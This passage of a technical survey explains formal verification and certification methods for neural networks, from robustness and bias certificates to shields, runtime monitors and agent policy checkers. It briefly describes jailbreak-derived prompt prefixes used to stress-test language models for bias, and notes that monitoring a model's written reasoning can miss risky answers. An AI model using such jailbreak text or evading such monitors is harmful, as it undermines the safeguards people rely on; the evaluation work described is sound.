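For a review that contains the word "dull", the certificate would guarantee that the model still classifies the review as negative if the numbers that represent "dull" (its embedding) change by a total of at most ε. A user wants to know whether replacing "dull" with "tedious" could change the classification. The proof rules this out only if the embedding of "tedious" is within ε of the embedding of "dull". The proof also covers changes to only one word, and the models classify text rather than generate it. Liu and colleagues describe the field as still "at a very early stage".

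Wang, Jin and colleagues work directly with synonyms in *CluCERT*. They adapt randomised smoothing to language models by having the system combine its answers to many altered versions of a prompt. The resulting certificate can cover only the substitutions its specification allows.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

The methods so far propagate bounds through a network's weights without using any understanding of how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the weights, what algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such an understanding to shorten proofs.

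Researchers trained 151 tiny one-layer, attention-only transformers to read four integers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. The networks all learned roughly the same method, which is to give more attention to larger numbers and copy the one that gets the most. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

A proof here has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any such network, returns a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one network. The record is much longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it contains.

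The longest proof runs the network on all 17 million possible inputs. A shorter one uses the structure of attention. It shows that the network gets 5, 12, 40, 31 right by checking simpler sequences, such as 5, 5, 40, 31 and 12, 12, 40, 31, which keep the largest and the last number and contain at most one other value. Even shorter proofs group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for the group, instead of checking each simpler sequence. If the worst case fails, the proof counts every sequence in the group as an error, including those the network gets right.

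These are the averages over the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Assume the worst about groups | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. Making the proof another 16 times shorter loosens the bound by 25 more points. How much a shorter proof loosens the bound depends partly on how well the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for networks whose attention followed the "larger numbers get more" rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations, counting an explanation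 as good if it gives a tight bound from a short proof.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. Attention combines several matrices, and a simplified version of each has a small error. Gross and colleagues could not say how these errors combine, so they had to assume the worst case. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors do not build up, which would make the problem worse in networks with many layers.

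For one of these networks, the second proof might establish that, given four integers drawn at random from 0 to 63, the network names the largest at least 95% of the time. This guarantee is very close to what a user would want, because it covers every input and concerns correct answers, not just stable ones. But it requires a formula for the right answer and a known distribution of inputs, neither of which is available for a general chatbot.

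### Proving that part of a network does the work

Researchers in interpretability often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour. They usually test a candidate by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and checking on sample inputs that the output barely changes. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. Write f for the whole network and f_C for the circuit with everything else held constant. The property is

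for all z in Z: ‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

where Z is a set of small regions around chosen inputs. The verifier checks this by placing the circuit beside the full network and giving both the same input, as in the two-copy method for fairness. A second property concerns the constants. It requires the circuit to stay within δ of the network's output when the remaining parts take any values that inputs in Z could produce.

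Hadad and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on image models, not language models. They report that tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling disagree with the full model.

The proof certifies that, in the regions it covers, this circuit alone gives nearly the same output as the whole network. Someone worried about deception would want a much stronger claim, for example that a particular circuit determines whether a model tells the truth. The proof does not establish what the circuit's computation means, or that it is the only circuit that meets this guarantee.

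In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, two circuits are both faithful and contain nothing superfluous, but they suggest different accounts of how the network works. The network combines six parts by exclusive or, an operation in which two equal bits cancel, and always outputs its second input, x₂. One part computes x₂ by itself, so it is a faithful circuit. Two other parts compute x₁ and "x₁ exclusive or x₂", which together also give x₂, so they form a second faithful circuit. Removing either part would break this circuit.

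### Bias over a distribution of prompts

For large models, most certificates come from sampling. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, introduced LLMCert-B, which compares a model's responses to prompts that differ only in a demographic term such as "man" or "woman". It bounds

Pr[D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0], for a set of prompts P₁, …, Pₛ drawn from Δ

Here L is the language model, D is a program that returns 0 if it detects no bias across the responses, and Δ is the chosen distribution of prompt sets. In one experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues took 250 sentences about professions and put random prefixes in front of them. They built the prefixes by mixing and corrupting known jailbreaks, which are texts that get models to ignore their safety training. Each certificate used 50 samples and the binomial bounds from the earlier section at 95% confidence.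 The table gives the average bounds for some of the models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken:

| Model | Unbiased responses without a prefix | Certified range with jailbreak prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92% to 100% |

An ordinary test without prefixes would have found almost no difference between these models. The number of results limits how high the scores can go. Even 50 unbiased results in a row give a lower bound of only 93%, and a bound of 99.9% would take about 3,700.

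A certificate for one profession guarantees, with 95% confidence, that if someone puts a random prefix from a given distribution before two given prompts, the detector will find no gender bias in the responses at least 80% of the time. This doesn't establish what the user wants to know, which is whether the model is unbiased, because the detector agrees with human judgement in only 76% of cases. A refusal also counts as unbiased, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The probability is an average over the prefixes, while an attacker would look for the worst one.

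*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a later system by two of the same researchers, makes such certificates easier to write. It is a programming language for specifying distributions of prompts. The user describes related questions or scenes as a graph, and the program builds prompts from random parts of it. One specification generates driving scenes for Qwen-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. For right turns in the rain, the model's responses were incorrect or unsafe with a probability of at least 90%. This certificate of failure is useful because it is enough to decide against letting the model drive, without a proof about all possible scenes.

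Long conversations weaken these guarantees. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, whatever came before, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all 50 turns of a conversation are safe is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by grouping similar states of a conversation. Other methods constrain the output. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk that remains when guardrails check text as the model generates it. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) lets a model withhold doubtful answers. On one structured-data task, Qwen2.5-14B released 388 of 600 outputs, with no violations among them.

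### Every likely response to one prompt

Sampling works poorly when harmful responses are rare. If a test finds none, the lower bound on their probability is zero, even if the test missed a very dangerous one. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using the probabilities that the model itself computes. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of known harmful responses therefore gives a valid lower bound, no matter how those responses were found. Nazeri and colleagues search for them by pushing the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful text. If the push works badly, the bound is lower but still valid.

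This method can show that a prompt is dangerous but never that it is safe, whereas BEAVER, a verifier by Wadhwa and colleagues, gives both lower and upper bounds on the probability that a response passes a check. It explores the tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks each completed response with a fixed program. If responses with a total probability of 65% have passed, 15% have failed, and 20% are unexplored, the probability of passing is between 65% and 85%. Nothing in this calculation is random, so the bounds hold with certainty.

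Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They combined ordinary test requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and called a prompt risky if the response fails the check more than 10% of the time. For toxicity, the check is a classifier called Detoxify. For code, it is a set of patterns for insecure programming. These are the results for 300 prompts per task:

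| Model | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided | Code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. The main difficulty was the length of the response, not the size of the model, since BEAVER only has to run the model. The responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, roughly a sentence or two, and the number of likely continuations grows quickly beyond that.

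Because the prompts were themselves a random sample, Wadhwa and colleagues could also bound the share of risky prompts in the whole distribution. In a third task, they asked models for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. They certified with 95% confidence that, for at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution, the model has a more than 10% chance of including one of these addresses in its first 16 tokens. This result holds for all five models, under one standard setting for how randomly they choose tokens. The certificate is good evidence that a model might reveal a person's address, whereas that person would want a guarantee that it won't.

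Wadhwa and colleagues also used BEAVER to show that checking only a model's written reasoning can miss risks in its answer. They had two reasoning models draft code in their reasoning and then give an answer. Among drafts that passed the security check, 22% for one model and 49% for the other led to an answer that BEAVER certified as risky.

### Frontier models

None of these results is a proof about a frontier model's weights. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the solvers and bounding methods from the earlier sections still apply only to small networks, although the paper predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a different approach that uses simpler abstract machines, which mathematicians already understand well.

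BEAVER could run on a frontier model, but it needs the probabilities of all likely next tokens, which companies generally don't disclose. A model's developer could use it before release, while outsiders can only send prompts and count the results. Lumos describes this kind of testing as giving the strongest kind of guarantee attainable for deployed systems.

Language models can help with certification by writing specifications. In tests of Lumos, leading models wrote correct specification programs without seeing any examples. Each program defines which prompts to draw and what counts as a good response, but the guarantee still comes from sampling. People also have to decide whether those prompts resemble the ones the model will receive.

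## Guarantees built from rules and monitors around a network

Suppose a network chooses the temperature for a boiler, and the next line of the program replaces any setting above 60°C with 60°C. The program then never requests more than 60°C, whatever the network's weights are. The proof takes one line, even for a network with a trillion parameters, because it depends only on the code that caps the setting.

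This works because the program can read its own output exactly. Guarantees are harder to make when safety depends on what happens several seconds later, or on what is in front of a camera.

### Output layers that enforce rules

A constraint layer is a final layer whose outputs always satisfy a given rule. For example, if a network predicts a lower and an upper estimate of a flood's height, the layer can replace the upper estimate with the larger of the two, so that the lower estimate never exceeds the upper one. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, cite PiShield as software that builds such layers.

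Rules can also connect a decision to what a network recognises. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network called a concept extractor takes the camera image and outputs a probability for each concept, say 90% for a red light and 20% for a pedestrian. The layer then adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the rule requires stopping. The only other combination, no red light and no pedestrian, has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the layer gives "stop" a probability of 92%. If the extractor is certain that there is a pedestrian, "go" gets a probability of exactly zero.

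Thirty yes-or-no concepts have over a billion combinations, so the sum can take too long to compute. Software can often regroup its terms into a much shorter sum.

The semantic loss, a method that needs less computation, penalises the network during training for outputs that break the rule but does not enforce the rule when the network is in use. Marconato and colleagues point out that such a network can still produce forbidden outputs unless training reduces the penalty to exactly zero, and even then it may do so on new inputs. A developer who reports that a network "learned the safety rules" may mean either method, but only the constraint layer provides a guarantee.

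### Shields

Checking each output separately is not enough when one action limits the choices available later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate this with a 100-litre hot-water tank. One to two litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and up to one litre flows out. Once opened or closed, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds. A learning program operates the valve and tries to save energy, but the tank must never overflow or run dry.

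Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but up to six litres could flow in before the valve may close again, and the tank could overflow. So the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, because up to three could drain away before a closed valve may reopen.

A computer can work out these limits by treating the problem as a game against the environment, which may choose any flow that the model allows. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one from which the controller has some strategy that avoids violations forever, whatever the environment does. The standard way to find these states is:

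1. Start with all the states in which no rule is broken.
2. Remove every state in which the environment can force the system out of the remaining set, whatever the controller does.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The game for the water tank has 602 states. The shield permits an action only if every state the action could lead to is in the final set. Every state in that set has at least one such action, so the shield always has an action to permit.

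A shield can give the learning program a list of permitted actions, or it can check the action the program chooses and replace it if necessary. The second arrangement works with a network that is already trained. The shield has to stay in place after training, because the network may never learn to avoid actions that the shield always replaces.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the specification with any learning program, and that a shield blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Both proofs depend on the model. If a faulty valve lets in three litres per second, the tank can overflow from 93 litres even though the shield is working as designed. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.

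Sometimes no action is completely safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulated world in which an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. For each action, a shield can compute the lowest probability of falling into the lava that the agent could still achieve afterwards, and block the action if that probability exceeds a threshold. This calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. An agent that instead takes a 1% risk at every step has a 63% chance of falling in within 100 steps.

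The toolkit can generate the model of this world with a single command because the world is a computer program. For a real tank or road, someone has to write the model and justify it.

### Fallback controllers and runtime monitors

Another design, called a Simplex architecture, lets the network act freely until a monitor detects that the system is about to leave the region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. The backup then takes over. It may be as crude as braking hard, which is much easier to analyse than a network.

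Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at no more than 20 metres per second, and full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. A camera network estimates the distance ten times a second, with an error of at most e = 3 metres, and the car travels up to 2 metres between estimates. The monitor applies this rule:

brake fully if the estimate is at most 25 + 2 + 3 = 30 metres

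If the estimate is above 30 metres, the true distance is above 27. At the next estimate, the car is still more than 25 metres away and can stop in time. The same argument applies at every later estimate, so a car that starts more than 25 metres away never hits the obstacle, whichever network does the rest of the driving.

The theorem guarantees that there is no collision if every estimate is within 3 metres of the truth. Suppose tests show that the error exceeds 3 metres in 0.1% of frames. At ten frames a second, the assumption fails about once every 100 seconds, or 36 times an hour. The theorem does not apply to a drive that includes such a frame.

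This does not mean that the car crashes every 100 seconds, because most bad frames will occur when the road is clear, and an estimate that is too short only causes unnecessary braking. But the proof does not show how often a bad frame leads to a crash. That depends on when the errors happen and how large they are, which engineers have to determine by testing.

They can also change the rule so that the theorem needs a weaker assumption. If the car brakes at 32 metres instead of 30, it can miss one estimate and still stop in time, so the theorem requires only that two bad frames never occur in a row. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, so fog that spoils one will probably spoil the next. If bad frames were independent, the weaker assumption would fail about once every 28 hours, but if they always came in runs of ten, it would fail about every 17 minutes.

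The monitor usually can't tell which frames are bad because it doesn't know the true distance. *Science of Safe AI* identifies this lack of ground truth at run time as the main limit on monitoring. A second sensor can reveal some errors. If the camera and a radar should each be within 3 metres of the truth but differ by more than 6, at least one of them is wrong and the car can brake. Both could still be wrong when they agree. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) describes NeuroStrata, a design for self-driving cars and drones that combines proofs at design time with checks at run time.

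### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

The braking proof works because one quantity, the distance to the obstacle, stays above 25 metres until the car brakes. A barrier certificate generalises this idea. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system. As in the first section, f is the network and g is the model of how the machine responds, so g(s, f(s)) is the state that follows s. The function must satisfy three conditions:

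- B(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(s) ≤ 0, then B(g(s, f(s))) ≤ 0

The states where B is at most zero form the set I from the first section. The system starts in this set, no step leaves it, and it contains no unsafe state, so the system stays safe forever.

In continuous time there is no next step, so g instead gives the rate at which the state changes. A simple replacement for the third condition is that B never increases as the system moves:

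∇B(s) · g(s, f(s)) ≤ 0 for all s

As an example in discrete steps, let s be a drone's height above or below its target in metres, and suppose that any state more than one metre from the target is unsafe. The controller is the small network f(s) = ReLU(−0.5s) − ReLU(0.5s), which equals −0.5s, so it moves the drone halfway back at each step. A gust w then moves the drone by up to 0.2 metres:

next s = s + f(s) + w

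With B(s) = |s| − 1, a drone within one metre of the target will be within 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres after the next step, so the third condition holds and the drone stays in the safe region forever. If gusts can reach 0.6 metres, the bound is 1.1 metres and the proof fails. In this case the danger is real, because a strong gust can push a drone at the edge of the region out of it.

A Lyapunov function V shows that a system approaches a target. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and it decreases at every step. Without wind, V(s) = |s| halves at each step, so a drone that starts one metre from the target is within a millimetre of it after ten steps.

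Such functions are hard to find by hand for a machine with many moving parts, so researchers often train a second network to serve as B or V. Training penalises it for breaking the conditions at sampled states. A verifier then checks the conditions for all states, and any counterexamples go back into the training data. The training need not be reliable, since the guarantee comes only from the final check. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique in α,β-CROWN can cut the time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. If no candidate passes, the system may be unsafe, or the training may have failed to find a certificate that exists.

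### Proofs about a network and a machine together

A tool can also follow all the starting states forward in time at once, instead of searching for a certificate. At each step it computes a region that contains every state the machine could be in. The region is usually a little too large, and the next step starts from it, so the excess can grow until the result is useless.

An annual competition tests tools on such problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) did on 12 benchmarks. Some of the results were:

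| System | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | Reach a height of about 1 metre and stay there, within 5 seconds | CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Robot, ordinary training | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 seconds | CORA took 412 seconds and CROWN-Reach 135; JuliaReach failed |
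| Robot, robust training | The same | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | Balance the pole by second 8 and hold it until second 10 | CORA proved it for a starting range 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | No tool proved it for the full starting range |

All the networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. A closed-loop proof has to bound the network's output each time the network acts. The cart's controller acts 50 times a second, so a proof covering ten seconds has to do this 500 times. Progress has also been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers five tools run on the same 12 benchmarks a year earlier. Four of those tools took part again the next year, and their verdicts hardly changed.

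The proofs also depend on how the benchmark describes the world outside the network. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. In the benchmark, an aircraft is about 130 feet above an intruder and descending, and the vertical gap must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. Pilots have some freedom in how strongly they follow an advisory. CORA and CROWN-Reach considered a pilot who always accelerates by the middle permitted amount, and one who always makes the choice that brings the aircraft closest together:

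| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

At 22.5 feet per second, whether the same networks pass depends on how the pilot is assumed to behave. The original requirement is stricter than either column because it covers every permitted sequence of choices. It is also stricter than the danger warrants, because a vertical gap below 100 feet after ten seconds is not yet a near collision when the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally.

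The ACAS Xu proofs described earlier concern single advisories. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft to find out whether the aircraft avoid each other. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Even under these favourable assumptions, they found situations where the original networks led to a collision.

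The result can also depend on how the controller's timing is modeled. In the single-pendulum benchmark, four tools checked the same network. Three modeled the controller as reading the angle every 0.05 seconds and holding its output in between, and they proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, modeled the controller as responding continuously and found a violation.

### A generator in place of the camera

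These benchmarks give the network exact measurements such as angles and speeds. A controller with a camera receives images instead, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. Zheng and colleagues also say that strong guarantees about such systems are difficult to give because suitable models are lacking and methods do not scale.

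In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried replacing the camera with an image generator. Their controller steers a Cessna with a camera on its wing as it taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second. The controller takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering angle.

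Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent other variation, such as where the painted dashes appear. The generator and the controller together form one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each cell, and computed which cells the aircraft could enter next.

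The result is that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway. If that error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The set of reachable cells then stops changing, so the aircraft stays in that region indefinitely.

The theorem covers only images the generator can produce, and a real image will rarely match one of those exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one. For the generator they used, the worst match differed slightly in the angle of the edge line. Closeness makes the result more plausible, but the proof doesn't extend to images that are merely close.

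The choice of generator also affects what the theorem covers. The generator often drew images with odd artefacts near the ends of the range for the two extra numbers, so Katz and colleagues reduced the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which is reasonable but changes the theorem's precondition. They also replaced a better generator with a simpler copy that a verifier could handle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists this replacement among the simplifications behind the proof, along with the reduction of the original 200 × 360 colour images. All the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, and other weather and times of day were left for later work.

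### Right answers from the wrong concepts

The driving layer described earlier guarantees that the car stops whenever the concept extractor reports a pedestrian or a red light. But training data often record only the correct action, not what is in the picture. An extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light, and vice versa, still makes the car stop at the right times. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues analysed such cases, known as reasoning shortcuts, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023).

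The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose the car becomes an emergency vehicle that may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the extractor outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the car drives on, which the new rule allows given those outputs. A formal proof that "the car always stops for pedestrians" would have the same defect if it used the extractor's output to define "pedestrian".

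Takemura and colleagues give a small example in which one can count the shortcuts. A network must learn to read pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. It never sees the correct digits and learns only two facts:

- the picture of 0 and the picture of 3 add up to 3
- the picture of 1 and the picture of 2 add up to 3

Suppose the network gives each picture a different digit. The first pair can be 0 and 3 or 1 and 2, in either order, and the second pair gets the other two digits, also in either order. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities, of which seven are wrong. All eight satisfy the rules exactly, so training on the rules doesn't favor the right one.

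Labelling the picture of 1 determines how both that picture and the picture of 2 are read, which leaves two possible readings overall. (Takemura and colleagues' count of four includes readings that give two pictures the same digit.) Adding more sums would also help. If the network learns that two pictures of 1 add up to 2 and two pictures of 0 add up to 0, only the correct reading remains.

More examples don't always solve the problem. Suppose the rule is exclusive or, which outputs 1 only if two bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the correct output for every possible example, so no amount of data of this kind can expose the error.

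Marconato and colleagues' overview compares ten remedies. The most direct is to label the concepts, but in the worst case someone has to label every combination of them. Adding rules can separate two concepts, for example by stating that red and green lights never appear together. This doesn't work for addition, because its rules are fixed. A third remedy requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which prevents it from merging two digits into one but not from swapping them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels.

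Researchers had tried four of the ten remedies on a set of real driving scenes, and none of the four prevented every shortcut.

When shortcuts remain, a system can at least indicate which concepts are doubtful. A method called *bears* trains five to ten extractors and encourages them to find different solutions. If some swap pedestrians with red lights and others don't, their average is uncertain about those two concepts but can stay confident about green lights. Developers can then collect labels only where the extractors disagree.

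Takemura and colleagues' algorithm can also determine, before training, whether a set of rules has only one solution. It is sound and complete, but the problem is coNP-complete, so the check may take exponential time. The algorithm also requires explicit rules over a fixed list of concepts.

### Policy checkers for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by making tool calls, which are requests for a program to do something such as search a database or send a payment. Developers can put a policy checker between the model and the tools. This is an ordinary program that checks each call against fixed rules and either passes it on or refuses it.

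Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service, and its checker permits a refund only if:

- the order exists and belongs to the customer who is logged in
- the customer paid for it within the last 30 days
- the shop has not already refunded it
- the amount is no more than the price

If every refund call goes through the checker and the checker's code is correct, every refund the agent makes satisfies these conditions according to the shop's records. This holds whatever the model writes, so the guarantee is stronger than any of the sampling certificates for language models in the previous section. The checker is small enough for programmers to verify by ordinary methods, and the proof remains valid when the shop changes models.

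The checker is a simple shield. It usually doesn't need to plan ahead as the water-tank shield does, because refusing a refund leaves everything as it was, whereas a car at high speed has no such harmless option. Some rules depend on history, such as the one against refunding an order twice, so the checker has to keep a record of past calls to enforce them.

The guarantee covers only which calls occur, so a permitted call can still be a bad decision. The agent might refund a customer who wanted a replacement, or refund the wrong order. It might refuse a customer who deserves a refund, because the rules limit refunds but never require them. It can also misstate the shop's policy to the customer, because the checker examines the agent's tool calls and not its replies.

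The shop could add a rule that only faulty products can be refunded. But its database doesn't record whether a product is faulty, so a person or the model has to judge that from the customer's description and photographs. If the model makes that judgement, the checker can guarantee only that the model classified the product as faulty before each refund.

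## Theorems on what cannot be guaranteed

Faster computers and better methods could remove some of the limits described so far, such as the timeouts on image classifiers. Other limits are theorems. Each theorem rules out something specific under its own assumptions. They don't prove that nobody can verify AI, though people sometimes cite them that way.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method quickly solves every puzzle. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

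Bollig shows how to turn any such puzzle into a ReLU network. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "not X₁", replace x₁ with 1 − x₁. Adding up these values for all k clauses gives the number of clauses that are satisfied, so a solution is a set of zeros and ones for which the network outputs k.

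The network also accepts fractions, and three inputs of 1/3 would satisfy the clause above. To close this loophole, two more units for each variable compute

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5

which is zero only if x is 0 or 1.

Suppose a verifier must prove that no input makes the clause count k while all these extra outputs are zero. Any counterexample solves the puzzle, and a proof shows that the puzzle has no solution. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast. A fast 3-SAT solver would also give a fast verifier, because once the sign of every unit's sum is given, checking for a counterexample involves only linear constraints. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, and if NP and coNP differ, as most experts believe, some true properties have no short proof, so even a verifier that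 always chose the best split would need a very long proof for them.

Edoardo Manino used this encoding for the SAT ReLU benchmark in the verification competition. The benchmark has 100 random puzzles, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it is meant to catch verifiers' mistakes, since the right answers are known in advance. A puzzle with 100 variables and 300 clauses becomes a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which is tiny by modern standards.

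The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks and specifications, and an image classifier is not designed to encode a puzzle. The theorem is consistent with α,β-CROWN solving about 95% of the regular competition instances in 2025. It also does not rule out a verifier that is always fast but sometimes returns "unknown", or training networks to be easy to verify.

*Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, an online guide, cites a proof by Lily Weng and colleagues that even approximating the distance to the nearest counterexample within any constant factor, such as ten, is NP-hard. A fast verifier can therefore certify a radius far smaller than the true one, and there may be no quick way to tell when it has.

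### Bounds that cannot get tighter

Fast verifiers rely on approximations, some of which have provable limits. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) studied interval bounds on a simple task. A network must output 1 and −1 alternately at the points 2, 4, 6 and so on along a line, and the verifier must prove that the output's sign stays the same within a distance α of each point.

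Interval bounds provably cannot certify robustness for any network with one hidden layer once there are 2/α + 5 points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, the threshold is nine points. Yet a robust network with one hidden layer always exists.

The reason is that the output has to zigzag. Each bend needs a ReLU unit, which stays on past that bend. Suppose the output's slope alternates between 1 and −1. The first unit has a slope of 1, and each later unit has a slope of 2 or −2 to reverse the direction. Just after the tenth unit switches on, the ten slopes add up to 1 or −1. Interval arithmetic does not account for this cancellation and adds the sizes of the slopes, which come to 1 + 9 × 2 = 19. Over a stretch of length 0.1, the true output changes by 0.1, but the computed interval is 1.9 wide. Having some units switch on in the opposite direction slows this growth but does not stop it.

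For deeper networks, Mirman and colleagues prove a limit with only three points, under the stricter requirement that the verifier succeed for every region around each point, right up to the boundary with its neighbour's region. No ReLU network of any shape can meet this requirement when verified with interval bounds. If the regions have any fixed gap between them, however, an earlier theorem implies that some network can.

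The theorems do not establish why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy, although Mirman and colleagues present them as an explanation. Photographs of different classes are usually much further apart than the distances of 2/255 or 8/255 used in certification, so there are gaps between their regions. Networks that interval analysis can certify should therefore exist, although they might be enormous, and training might never find them.

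Linear bounds are tighter than intervals but also have a limit. The two-unit network from the section on proofs had a true maximum of 2, while its linear bound was 3. No other choice of lines could lower that bound. Each unit's sum z lies between −2 and 2, and the graph of its output against z includes the points (−2, 0) and (2, 2). A convex region contains the line segment between any two of its points, so any convex region around the graph must also contain (1, 1.5). At the input (1, 0), both sums are 1. A verifier that encloses each unit in its own convex region must therefore allow both units to output 1.5, for a total of 3.

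Researchers call this the convex relaxation barrier. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds of this type exactly. These bounds were not much better than those from existing, faster methods.

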